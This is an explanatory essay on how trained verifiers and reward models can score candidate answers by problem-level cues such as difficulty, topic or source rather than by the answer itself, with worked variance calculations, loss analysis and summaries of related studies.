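# How verifiers and reward models learn to judge answers without reading them

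## What a verifier is trained on and what an answer-independent cue is

A verifier is a model trained to predict, from a problem and an answer, whether the answer is correct. Developers use verifiers to choose among a language model's answers, to filter training data, and to supply the reward when training other models. These uses require the verifier's output to depend on the answer, but it may not. A language model gets some problems right on nearly every attempt and others wrong on nearly every attempt, so a verifier that has learned only to tell easy problems from hard ones can predict most of the correctness labels.

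Suppose a language model attempts 200 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. Its attempts are right 90 percent of the time on each easy problem and 10 percent of the time on each hard one. A verifier that outputs "correct" for every attempt at an easy problem and "wrong" for every attempt at a hard one is 90 percent accurate without using anything in the attempts themselves. But if someone uses this verifier to pick the best of sixteen attempts at one hard problem, it gives all sixteen the same score, so the choice is random.

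Those numbers are invented, but developers have seen this pattern in practice. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, describe training a verifier for competition mathematics at ByteDance. They removed two kinds of problem from the training data: easy ones with only correct attempts and hard ones with only wrong attempts. Both, they write, push the verifier towards identifying how hard a problem is instead of finding the mistake. A comparison run that kept these problems reached lower accuracy, and the gap widened as training went on. This shows that the problems did harm, but it does not quite show that guessing from difficulty was the reason, because the comparison measured overall accuracy and not how the verifier trained on all the problems reached its verdicts.

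### How developers build a verifier

The usual recipe for training a verifier comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021), which applied it to grade-school mathematics. It starts with problems that have reference results. A model called the *generator* samples several *candidate answers* to each problem. A candidate answer is one full response, including any written reasoning, and its last line is the *final answer*. Each candidate answer is labeled 1 if its final answer agrees with the reference and 0 if it does not. Developers then train the verifier on records that each contain a problem, a candidate answer and its label.

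Heimdall followed this procedure with 16 candidate answers per problem. A rule-based program labelled the answers, and Shi and Jin removed the generator's long private reasoning, so the verifier received only the summary that follows it. Their verifier writes out its own reasoning and ends with a 1 or a 0. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of +1 if that digit matches the label and −1 otherwise. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier outputs a probability that the candidate answer is correct instead of writing a verdict.

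The label depends only on the final answer, so a candidate answer that reaches the right number through a faulty step still gets a 1, as Cobbe and colleagues point out. Similarly, a correct verdict gets the same +1 whether the verifier checked every step or just recognised a hard problem.

The generator samples several candidate answers per problem, so many records share a problem. The *solve rate* is the fraction of a generator's candidate answers to one problem that are correct. If 12 of 16 are correct, the solve rate is 0.75. It depends on both the problem and the generator, so a stronger generator will have a higher solve rate on the same problem. A *mixed problem* is one whose sampled candidate answers include both correct and incorrect ones. Heimdall's filter kept only mixed problems.

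Much of the relevant evidence comes from scorers that are not verifiers in this strict sense. A *reward model* scores candidate answers, and its scores are used to train other models or select among their outputs. Most reward models learn from human preferences, where no reference result exists. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls trained verifiers "outcome reward models", treats them as a relatively niche relative of preference-trained reward models, and notes that the literature uses the name in more than one way. Other scorers are *prompted judges*, general-purpose language models that are instructed to grade an answer but not trained to do so. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 off-the-shelf models in this role. A prompted judge has not been trained on labels for a particular generator's answers, so it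 cannot have learned from them which problems that generator fails, though it may still have learned that olympiad problems are generally hard.

### Learning from one answer or from two

In *pointwise training*, the model learns from one labelled candidate answer at a time. Training raises the answer's score when the label is 1 and lowers it when the label is 0. Heimdall and the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues were both trained this way. The model can reduce its error by using anything that helps predict the label, and the difficulty of the problem helps a good deal.

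In *pairwise training*, the model learns from pairs of candidate answers to the same problem, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Training pushes the better answer's score above the other's. The standard formula, due to Bradley and Terry, uses only the difference between the two scores, so anything the problem adds equally to both cancels out.

Any score can be split into a *problem-level part*, which depends only on the problem, and an *answer-level part*, which varies between candidate answers to the same problem. For example, a verifier might score three answers to an easy problem 0.93, 0.90 and 0.87, and three answers to a hard problem 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. Nearly all the variation among these six scores is problem-level.

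How much that matters depends on how the verifier is used. In *best-of-n selection*, the generator samples n candidate answers to a problem and the user keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Only the answer-level part of the score can affect this choice, so a verifier without that part would gain nothing from more candidates. *AgentV-RL* (2026) uses a verifier rewarded with the same +1 and −1 to choose among 32, 64 or 128 candidates. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, a version with 4 billion parameters reached 73.8 percent with 32 candidates and 79.0 percent with 128.

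But when a developer filters a dataset by pooling candidate answers to thousands of problems and keeping the top third by score, the problem-level part of the score helps determine which answers are kept.

Ranking can be measured along the same division. *Within-problem AUROC* is the probability that a correct answer outscores an incorrect answer to the same problem, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. *Pooled AUROC* is the same probability when the two answers can come from any problems. The verifier in the invented case gives every answer to a problem the same verdict, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5, while its pooled AUROC is 0.90.

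### Shortcuts and answer-independent cues

Machine-learning researchers call this sort of success shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. Ordinary test data come from the same source as the training data and share its regularities, so you can't tell a shortcut from the intended rule by its test score. Distinguishing them requires test data that differ systematically from the training data.

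In one of their examples, a classifier learned to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, then did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. That gave reasonably good predictions with little information about any patient's lungs. Similarly, a verifier that marks every attempt at a hard problem wrong recognises the problem and relies on its solve rate.

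An *answer-independent cue* is anything that predicts the label and stays the same whichever candidate answer is shown. The obvious example is the problem's difficulty. The problem's topic can also be a cue if the generator is good at algebra and bad at geometry, and so can its source if the training set mixes school exercises with olympiad questions. The length of the candidate answer is not an answer-independent cue, even if it predicts the label well, because it varies between candidates.

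### Two neighbouring failures

Ignoring the answer is easy to confuse with two other faults that researchers report in verifiers and reward models.

A scorer can ignore the problem and judge only whether a candidate answer is coherent reasoning. It would then give a good score to a sound solution to a different problem. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found something like this in reward models for mathematics, whose scores changed little when the problem statement was missing.

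A scorer can also judge an answer only by its style. Length is the best-documented cue. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes reward models that often score long responses highly whether or not they help, and it also lists a preference for exclamation marks. *SteerRM* (2026) adds politeness and formatting. The benchmark RM-Bench measures the effect of style by pairing a better answer with a worse one and varying the style of each. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy setting, and the worse answer has it in the hard setting. An ordinary reward model used as the control in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) picked the better answer 87.6 percent of the time in the easy setting, 70.0 percent in the normal one and 42.0 percent in the hard one, which is below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

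These faults affect best-of-n selection differently. A scorer that ignores the answer gives all candidate answers to a problem the same score, so selecting with it is a random draw. A scorer that judges by style gives the candidates different scores, but for the wrong reasons, and can do worse than a random draw. A scorer that ignores the problem may still rank the candidates usefully, since incoherent reasoning is often wrong. Real scorers can combine these faults. For example, most of a verifier's score might depend on the difficulty of the problem and the rest on the length of the answer.

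### Earlier cases of guessing from half the input

Language researchers found the same problem in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, the best-known dataset, it was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent for always giving the most common label. This worked because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses, one of each kind for every premise, took shortcuts. To contradict a premise, for example, many used "nobody" or "no".

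Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, repeated the test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model beat always choosing the most common label on six of them. On one of those six, it also beat every published system that used both sentences.

Full models seemed to rely on the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The strongest full model they tried scored 93.4 percent on the first group and 72.7 percent on the second.

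Visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture, had a similar history. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the main dataset of the time, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87 percent accuracy without looking at the picture, because people had asked about things they could see. A model given only the question scored 48.2 percent overall, while the best system with access to the image scored 60.4 percent.

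Goyal and colleagues repaired the dataset by finding, for most questions, a second, similar picture that gave a different answer. Without retraining, the best system fell to 54.2 percent on the new test data. They also explained that answers have to vary for each question. Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would leave the cue intact, because particular kinds of question would still go with particular answers.

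### What carries over to verifiers

That last argument applies to verifiers almost unchanged. In the invented case at the start, exactly half of all candidate answers are correct, yet the problem alone still predicts 90 percent of the labels. The counterpart of the two pictures is the mixed problem, which appears with both a correct and an incorrect answer, so no answer-independent cue can label both correctly.

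The test also applies to verifiers. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the steps: choose a part of the input, reduce every training and test example to that part, train a new model from scratch on the reduced examples, and test that model. For a verifier, the result is a *problem-only baseline*, a predictor trained on the same labels with the candidate answer removed from its input.

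A partial-input baseline can score poorly on a dataset that still contains cues to the label. Feng and colleagues showed this by planting one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the two words together revealed the label but neither did alone. Every partial-input baseline failed on that dataset, though a model that saw both the premise and the hypothesis could solve it without understanding either.

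A strong baseline shows that a cue exists, but not whether a given scorer uses it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and name the step that went wrong. In 310 of 311 logs from one system, the agent's written reasoning happened to stop at the faulty step. Judges trained on the labels scored 99.7 percent or more, then lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after that step. Prompted judges lost at most 9 points, which suggests they relied on the cue much less. This cue is inside the log being judged, so it is not answer-independent, but the contrast gives some reason to expect shortcuts to be a bigger problem in trained verifiers than in prompted judges.

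The solve rate is not a spurious cue, unlike the word "nobody" in sentence-pair data. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) observes that guessing the relation between two sentences from only one of them is ill-defined, since in principle both should be necessary. "Nobody" predicted contradiction only because of crowd workers' habits. The solve rate is a property of the generator, so fresh samples from the same generator would show it again.

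An ideal verifier would even use the solve rate, because ignoring it discards information about whether the answer is correct. Suppose a careful reading of a candidate answer yields evidence that favours "correct" by four to one. The probability that the answer is correct is then about 0.97 if the solve rate is 0.9, but only about 0.31 if the solve rate is 0.1.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much that information helps reward models select responses, using human ratings of helpfulness instead of correctness labels. They pooled responses to 378 problems and kept the 30 percent with the highest scores. Then they subtracted from each score the reward model's average for that problem, estimated from separate responses, and selected again. The responses selected after the subtraction were less helpful for all six reward models in the main comparison, by 0.07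 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The subtraction would not have changed best-of-n selection with the same models, because it doesn't change how responses to the same problem are ranked.

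## How the problem alone predicts the label

If half the problems are easy, with a solve rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a solve rate of 0.1, a predictor that receives only the problem can be right 90 percent of the time.

The variance of the labels is a better measure than accuracy of how much of the label the problem explains. When every problem has a solve rate of 0.9, always outputting "correct" scores 90 percent, even though the problem explains none of the differences between labels.

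### Splitting the variance of the labels

Let Y be the label of a candidate answer, either 1 or 0, and let s be the solve rate of its problem. Half of the labels in the example are 1, so their mean is 0.5. Every label is 0.5 away from that mean, so the variance is 0.5 squared, or 0.25.

The distance from the mean to a label has two pieces: from the mean to the problem's solve rate (s − 0.5), and from the solve rate to the label (Y − s). Square their sum, average over all candidate answers, and only the two squares remain. The cross term vanishes because the first piece is the same for every answer to a problem, while the second averages to zero over those answers. The result is the law of total variance:

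Var(Y) = Var(s) + E[s(1 − s)]

Here E means the average over problems. The first term on the right is the variance between problems. Each solve rate in the example is 0.4 away from the mean of 0.5, so this term is 0.4² = 0.16. The second term is the variance within problems, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both easy and hard problems. The problem therefore accounts for 0.16 of the label's total variance of 0.25, or 64 percent.

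Squared prediction error splits the same way. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25, and one that outputs the solve rate has an error of 0.09. A verifier that checked every answer perfectly would have zero error without using the solve rate. So the problem alone can explain 64 percent of the variance, but a verifier that read the answer well enough could explain that portion too.

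The share depends on how far apart the solve rates lie:

| Solve rates | Best accuracy from the problem alone | Share of label variance between problems |
|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 90% | 64% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 75% | 33% |
| Half 0.6, half 0.4 | 60% | 4% |
| All 0.9 | 90% | 0% |

Real datasets can be nearly as imbalanced as the last row. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) describes a reward-model dataset in which 86.86 percent of the answers are labeled "correct", so the paper focuses its evaluation on detecting the incorrect ones.

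Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the same law to benchmark scores, calling the first term data variance and the second prediction variance. Wang reports that prediction noise typically exceeds data noise in the difference between two models' scores on the same problems, where much of the difficulty the models share cancels out. A verifier's training labels usually come from one generator and keep all of that difficulty, so this finding does not mean that the problem explains less than half of the label's variance.

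### The ideal score as a solve rate plus a correction

The ideal score for a candidate answer is the probability that it is correct, given everything in the problem and the answer. It has two parts:

ideal score = solve rate + correction

The solve rate is the problem-level part, and the correction is the answer-level part. The correction averages to zero over the generator's answers to a problem. For example, if nine in ten answers to an easy problem are correct, a perfect checker's correction is +0.1 for each correct answer and −0.9 for each wrong one, so the nine correct answers balance the wrong one.

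A less certain reading gives smaller corrections. With the four-to-one evidence from the earlier example, the correction is +0.07 on an easy problem and +0.21 on a hard one. The corrections differ because probabilities can't go above 1. The same evidence adds 1.39 to both scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the answer is correct.

The solve rate is often easier to learn than how to judge individual answers. In one problem from GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics dataset that Cobbe and colleagues released, someone sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. To judge an answer of 96, a verifier has to work out that 48 plus 24 is 72, or find the wrong step, but it can estimate the solve rate just by recognising a short word problem with two steps. What it learns about the solve rate also applies to other short word problems, while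 mistakes in different answers may have little in common.

Confidence scores also separate correct from incorrect answers more easily across problems than within one. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested several scores computed from the generator's token-level outputs (a token is a word or part of one). One of them, the logit gap, ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 80.1 percent of the time when the answers were to different problems, but only 58.3 percent when they were to the same problem. Accuracy was higher across problems in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score. These scores involve no training on correctness labels, so the result shows how easily a confidence signal separates answers but doesn't show what a verifier learns.

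The correction isn't always the harder part, though. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked small language models to write conclusions and graded the results. Ten features of the visible answer, such as length, format and completeness, predicted correctness with a pooled AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, because these models failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions. A verifier trained on such answers could learn a large correction without checking any reasoning.

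### Where problem-level cues come from

The most general cue is how difficult a problem is for the particular generator, which differs somewhat from how difficult it is for people. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared the two on problems from a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. A simple model that used only the words in each problem had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty, but only 0.25 to 0.47 with the solve rates of three language models, one of them run at three levels of reasoning effort.

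The solve rate can change with the settings used to sample answers. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, sampled GSM8K solutions from a 2.6-billion-parameter model. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6 percent of the solutions were marked correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2 percent of the solutions with a readable final answer were correct. Many of the labels from the 224-token run reflected the limit rather than the model's mathematical ability, so a verifier trained on them could do well by predicting which problems need long solutions.

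A problem's topic also helps predict the label. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, illustrate this with a friend, Alice, who dabbles in many languages. Someone who speaks only English can guess how likely Alice is to make a mistake, without understanding a word she says, by recognising the language from its sound and looking up her error rate in a spreadsheet.

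The problem's length also helps predict the label, though usually less. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) finds that a programming problem's length predicts better than chance whether a model's first attempt will pass the tests. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a predictor that used only the problem's word count had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.73, depending on the model and how it produced its answers.

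When a dataset draws on several sources, a problem's source can predict its label. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, measured this for a related label, whether a problem is answerable. In the SelfAware benchmark, answerable and unanswerable problems come from different sources, and a classifier that used only the words in the problem separated them with an AUROC of 0.87. In CREPE, where both kinds are real user questions from one Reddit forum, the AUROC was 0.59.

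Merging datasets with different label balances creates this kind of cue even if neither dataset had one. Suppose a developer combines equal numbers of answers from two datasets, one with 80 percent correct answers and the other with 20 percent. Even if all the problems within each dataset are equally hard, a model can reach 80 percent accuracy by recognising which dataset a problem came from, and the dataset accounts for 36 percent of the label variance.

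Differences of this size occur in practice. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on several datasets. Accuracy ranged from 10.7 to 44.3 percent on GSM8K and from 45.8 to 80.3 percent on problems asking which country a city is in. The ranges don't overlap, so all six models did better on the cities. A verifier trained on both sets could get much better at predicting the label by telling a word problem from a city name.

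### Predicting correctness before any answer exists

One way to measure how well the problem alone predicts the label is to predict correctness before the generator has written anything. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this idea in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) as P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each problem. If 20 were correct, they added 20 copies of the problem labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training data. They then added an output to the language model and fine-tuned the model to predict the label.

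P(IK) is trained on the same records a verifier would train on, but with the candidate answers deleted. It is therefore a problem-only baseline, and it minimises its training loss by outputting each problem's solve rate.

Kadavath and colleagues measured how often a problem with a solve rate above 0.5 received a higher P(IK) than one with a lower solve rate. This frequency, the AUROC, was 0.864 on new trivia problems for a 52-billion-parameter model trained on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Without further training, it was 0.928 on simple arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on GSM8K and 0.606 on a story-completion task. Adding the arithmetic, Python and story tasks to the training data, but not GSM8K, raised the GSM8K figure to 0.752.

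Kadavath and colleagues note that the model might be learning how hard a problem is in general rather than whether it can answer the problem itself. They compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes. The distinction matters little for a verifier's shortcut, because neither kind of knowledge depends on the answer being judged.

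Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested the idea on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using a much simpler predictor. They gave each model a problem and recorded its internal activations at the problem's last token. Then they let it answer once and graded the answer. They averaged the activations for problems the model got right, and separately for those it got wrong, and defined a "correctness direction" as the direction from one average to the other. A new problem's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. A simple predictor trained on a model's activations, like this one, is called a *probe*.

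The probe was compared with an "assessor", a classifier whose only input was a numerical representation of the problem's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. Both were trained on TriviaQA and tested on five other datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models.

| Test dataset | Probe on the generator's activations | Assessor on the problem's text |
|---|---|---|
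| TriviaQA (new problems) | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| GSM8K | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

Neither predictor transferred well to GSM8K, where neither scored far above the 0.5 expected from chance. GSM8K problems may still contain cues, because when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset separately, it worked reasonably well on new problems from that dataset. The directions from the smaller datasets mostly pointed different ways, which they take as a sign that some of the probes had learned cues specific to one dataset. A verifier trained and tested on the same mix of problems could still benefit from such cues.

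The assessor is more like a verifier than the probe is, since a verifier usually reads text and has no access to the generator's activations. On new trivia problems, the assessor beat the probe for five of the six models. On the other datasets it usually did worse than the probe, and on arithmetic its predictions were often worse than chance. A shortcut learned from problem text may therefore score well in ordinary tests but fail on new kinds of problem.

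The probe also learned the cue from little data. It worked well after training on 160 trivia problems, and 2,560 were enough to match the result from the full set of more than 48,000.

Asking models to state their confidence worked much less well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tried this with the same models and got an AUROC between 0.502 and 0.643 on TriviaQA. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that the confidence six models stated before answering predicted correctness barely better than always guessing the more common label, while classifiers trained on internal activations at the first output token reached about 75 percent accuracy. This fits the earlier suggestion that trained scorers are more exposed to the shortcut than prompted judges, but it isn't strong evidence, because difficulty could still influence a prompted judge that fails to report it when asked.

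### Newer results on mathematics, code and medicine

The failure on GSM8K left open whether a probe trained on mathematics could predict success in mathematics, and Lugoloobi and colleagues found that it could. They estimated solve rates from 50 answers per problem for smaller models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort. On the competition problems, the correlation between the probe's prediction and the solve rate was 0.64 for two mathematics models. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort.

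In a second test, the probe predicted whether the most common of five final answers would be correct. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort but was worse than the simple one at predicting the solve rate. Stronger reasoning may make the problem a poorer guide to the label, but some of the decline could also come from the probe having fewer failures to learn from.

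For code, the probe predicted whether at least one of five attempts would pass. It reached AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91 for two small coding models, but a classifier using only the words in the problem reached 0.84 and 0.86. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code.

How well the solve rate can be predicted from the problem varies a great deal between subjects. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained predictors for a model with 4 billion parameters, to decide when it should reason at length or pass a problem to a person. A classifier given only the problem's text had an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a collection of general reasoning tasks, but 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical exam problems. Probes on the model's activations before it answered did somewhat better, with 0.81 on BBH and 0.63 on MedQA.

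After the model answered, the figures rose to 0.92 on BBH and 0.83 on MedQA. The answer therefore added much more on the medical problems. Alkiek and colleagues explain that the difficulty of these problems depends on whether the model knows a particular fact.

They also fine-tuned the model so that its activations would predict correctness better. This raised the AUROC of the probe that read the finished answer by 0.12 on MedQA and 0.09 on BBH, but the probe that read only the problem gained at most 0.04. Most of the information these probes could get from the problem was already easy to extract, while recognising a correct answer took further training.

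### From an available cue to a verifier's verdict

Like any partial-input baseline, these predictors show that a cue is available, but they don't show that a particular verifier relies on it. Researchers train a probe specifically to find the cue, while a verifier trained on the same labels may find a better way to predict them. Kirin makes a similar point about the model that produces the answers, comparing a probe to a stethoscope because it can pick up something from the outside that the model itself may not use.

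Kirin's own results show how the two kinds of signal can mix. A probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic problems, before the model had stated an answer. Between two answers to the same problem, the probe scored the correct one higher 74 percent of the time, which difficulty can't explain. Yet across 1,164 problems, the model's token confidence combined with simple facts about the problem predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. That comparison alone would have suggested that the probe had only learned difficulty. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, which is to take a high pooled figure as evidence that a probe has learned more than difficulty. Difficulty alone could produce any of the pooled figures the paper examines, however high.

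Kapoor and colleagues ran the experiment closest to training a verifier. They fine-tuned language models on about 20,000 graded answers to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. To test whether these models had learned only which topics tend to get wrong answers, they trained another version with every answer in the training data replaced by an incorrect one. The labels still described the original answers, so the model could predict them only from the problem.

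This version did surprisingly well on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, matching a probe trained on the real answers without changing the underlying language model. But it did much worse than the estimator fine-tuned on the real answers, which must therefore have learned something from them. The gap doesn't show how much the fine-tuned estimator still relied on the problem, because Kapoor and colleagues graded only one answer per problem and could not compare the estimator's scores for different answers to the same problem.

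## What different training losses reward

A training loss is the measure of error that training reduces. Some losses reward a verifier for predicting the solve rate and others give it nothing for doing so. To see which do what, write the score as the sum of its two parts:

score = g(x) + h(x, y)

The term g is the part of the score that depends only on the problem x, and h is the part that also depends on the candidate answer y. We define h to average zero over the generator's answers to each problem, so g is the average score for that problem.

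### Pointwise losses

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier with squared error, the square of the gap between the verifier's output and the label Y. The gap has two pieces, one from g to the solve rate s and one from the answer-level part h to the label's own distance from s. The cross term vanishes again, which leaves:

average squared error = E[(s − g)²] + E[(Y − s − h)²]

The first term depends only on g, and the second only on h. In the example with solve rates of 0.9 and 0.1, if a verifier outputs 0.5 for every answer, the first term is 0.16, which is the variance between problems, and the second is 0.09. Learning the solve rates removes the first term, so learning g lowers the loss by exactly the between-problem variance.

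Learning g doesn't reduce what the verifier can still gain from h, because the second term stays at 0.09 either way. So squared error doesn't favour the shortcut over reading the answer. But in this example g brings the larger gain, and it is often easier to learn. A verifier that trains only briefly, or that can't follow the reasoning, may learn little besides g.

Lambert follows later work that uses cross-entropy instead. The verifier turns its score into a probability p with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss is −log p for a correct answer and −log(1 − p) for an incorrect one, and its derivative with respect to the score is p − Y. The average of this derivative over the answers to one problem is the mean of p minus the solve rate. Training therefore adjusts g until the verifier's average probability for the problem matches the solve rate.

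In the example, always outputting 0.5 gives a cross-entropy of 0.693 and outputting the solve rate gives 0.325, so g alone removes 53 percent of the loss. The reduction is roughly proportional to the between-problem variance, and nearly proportional when the solve rates are similar. Cobbe and colleagues also tried cross-entropy and found that the choice of loss made a negligible difference.

Heimdall's reward of +1 or −1 has the same property. On these problems, a verifier that judged by difficulty alone would average a reward of 0.8, compared with 0 for always giving the same verdict and 1 for perfect checking.

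In the usual recipe, Cobbe and colleagues leave the problem's tokens out of the loss and train only on predictions made at the answer's tokens. The verifier can learn g just as well this way, because it still has the problem in its input when it makes those predictions.

### Pairs of answers to the same problem

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a strength of e^(score). The probability that answer A beats answer B is A's share of their combined strength:

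P(A beats B) = e^(score A) / (e^(score A) + e^(score B)) = σ(score A − score B)

The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(score A). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the observed preference. Write y⁺ for the better answer and y⁻ for the worse one. When both belong to the same problem, the loss is:

−log σ(g(x) + h(x, y⁺) − g(x) − h(x, y⁻)) = −log σ(h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻))

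The part of the score that depends only on the problem cancels out. If the better answer scores 2 and the worse one scores 1, the formula gives the better one a 73 percent chance of winning, and the loss is 0.31. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same chance and loss.

So this loss doesn't reward learning the solve rate, but it doesn't push g to zero either. Adding any function of the problem to the scores doesn't change the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a formal proposition. Other things then determine g, such as the model's pretraining or side effects of learning h. For example, if detailed answers usually win, the model may learn to score detail highly, and then give high scores to every answer to a problem that calls for detail.

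As a result, scores for different problems are not comparable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) faced this in *Helping or Herding?* when they combined several reward models. If each model adds a different constant for the same problem, the median or the lowest of their scores is meaningless. They added a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's scores, which pulls their midpoint towards zero. This determines the constant g, but it centres easy and hard problems at the same point, so the scores don't reflect how likely answers to a given problem are to be correct in general. They note that pointwise reward models need no such adjustment.

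*WildReward* (2026) tested comparability directly by measuring pooled AUROC on real chatbot conversations. Conventional reward models did worse than one trained to predict user satisfaction with each response on a single scale.

The cancellation comes from the pairing as much as from the Bradley–Terry formula. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, split each pair into two records, one labeled winner and the other loser, and trained an ordinary classifier on them. This is pointwise training, but if both answers in each pair are to the same problem, every problem has as many winners as losers. The share of winners then doesn't vary between problems, so the classifier gains nothing from learning which problems are easy. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, the classifier's loss also constrains g, because it penalises an average probability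 other than one half.

In the experiments with simulated human preferences, these classifiers generally produced better best-of-n selections than Bradley–Terry models, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of the preferences were wrong. Labels from a reference result may often be that accurate, so the classifiers' advantage may not carry over to verifiers.

Removing the reward for g doesn't ensure that h measures correctness. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) splits a judge's error into a constant for each problem and a part that varies with the response, and notes that only the varying part can change which candidate wins. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument, not experimental evidence, that Bradley–Terry reward models struggle to learn whether a mathematical answer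 is correct and rely on substitutes such as the solution's level of detail.

Pointwise verifiers may rely on such substitutes too. Cobbe and colleagues found that selection still worked well with a verifier much smaller than the generator, and suggested that the verifier may often use fairly coarse heuristics. Any such heuristics must be in h, because g can't help choose between answers to the same problem.

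### Pairs of answers to different problems

The Bradley–Terry formula can also compare answers to different problems. In that case, g no longer cancels, so the predicted preference depends on g(x₁) − g(x₂) as well as on the difference in h. Sun and colleagues still recommend such comparisons because they expect annotators to label them more accurately.

They assume that annotators are more likely to choose the better answer when the gap in quality is larger, and that the chance of choosing correctly is σ(β × gap), where β is the annotator's skill. If the quality of answers to one problem is normally distributed and β is 1, annotators label 67.5 percent of pairs correctly when the variance is 1 and 72.5 percent when it is 2.

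Answers to different problems also differ because average answer quality varies from problem to problem. If those averages are normally distributed too, comparing across problems has the same effect as adding the variance between problems to the variance within them. Sun and colleagues prove a more general version, which assumes that quality has a symmetric distribution with a single peak and that accuracy rises with the quality gap at a diminishing rate.

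But the additional gap comes entirely from differences between the problems. The table uses their accuracy figures for a within-problem variance of 1. It also shows how often the better answer belongs to the problem with the higher average, calculated from the same normal distributions.

| Variance between problems | Pairs the annotator labels correctly | Pairs where the problems alone give the better answer |
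|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 72.5% | 75% |
| 3 | 77.8% | 83% |
| 9 | 84.3% | 90% |

So as the labels become more accurate, they become easier to predict without reading either answer. The same happens with correctness labels. In the example with solve rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a model given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one can pick the correct one 90 percent of the time by choosing the answer to the easier problem and guessing when the problems are equally hard.

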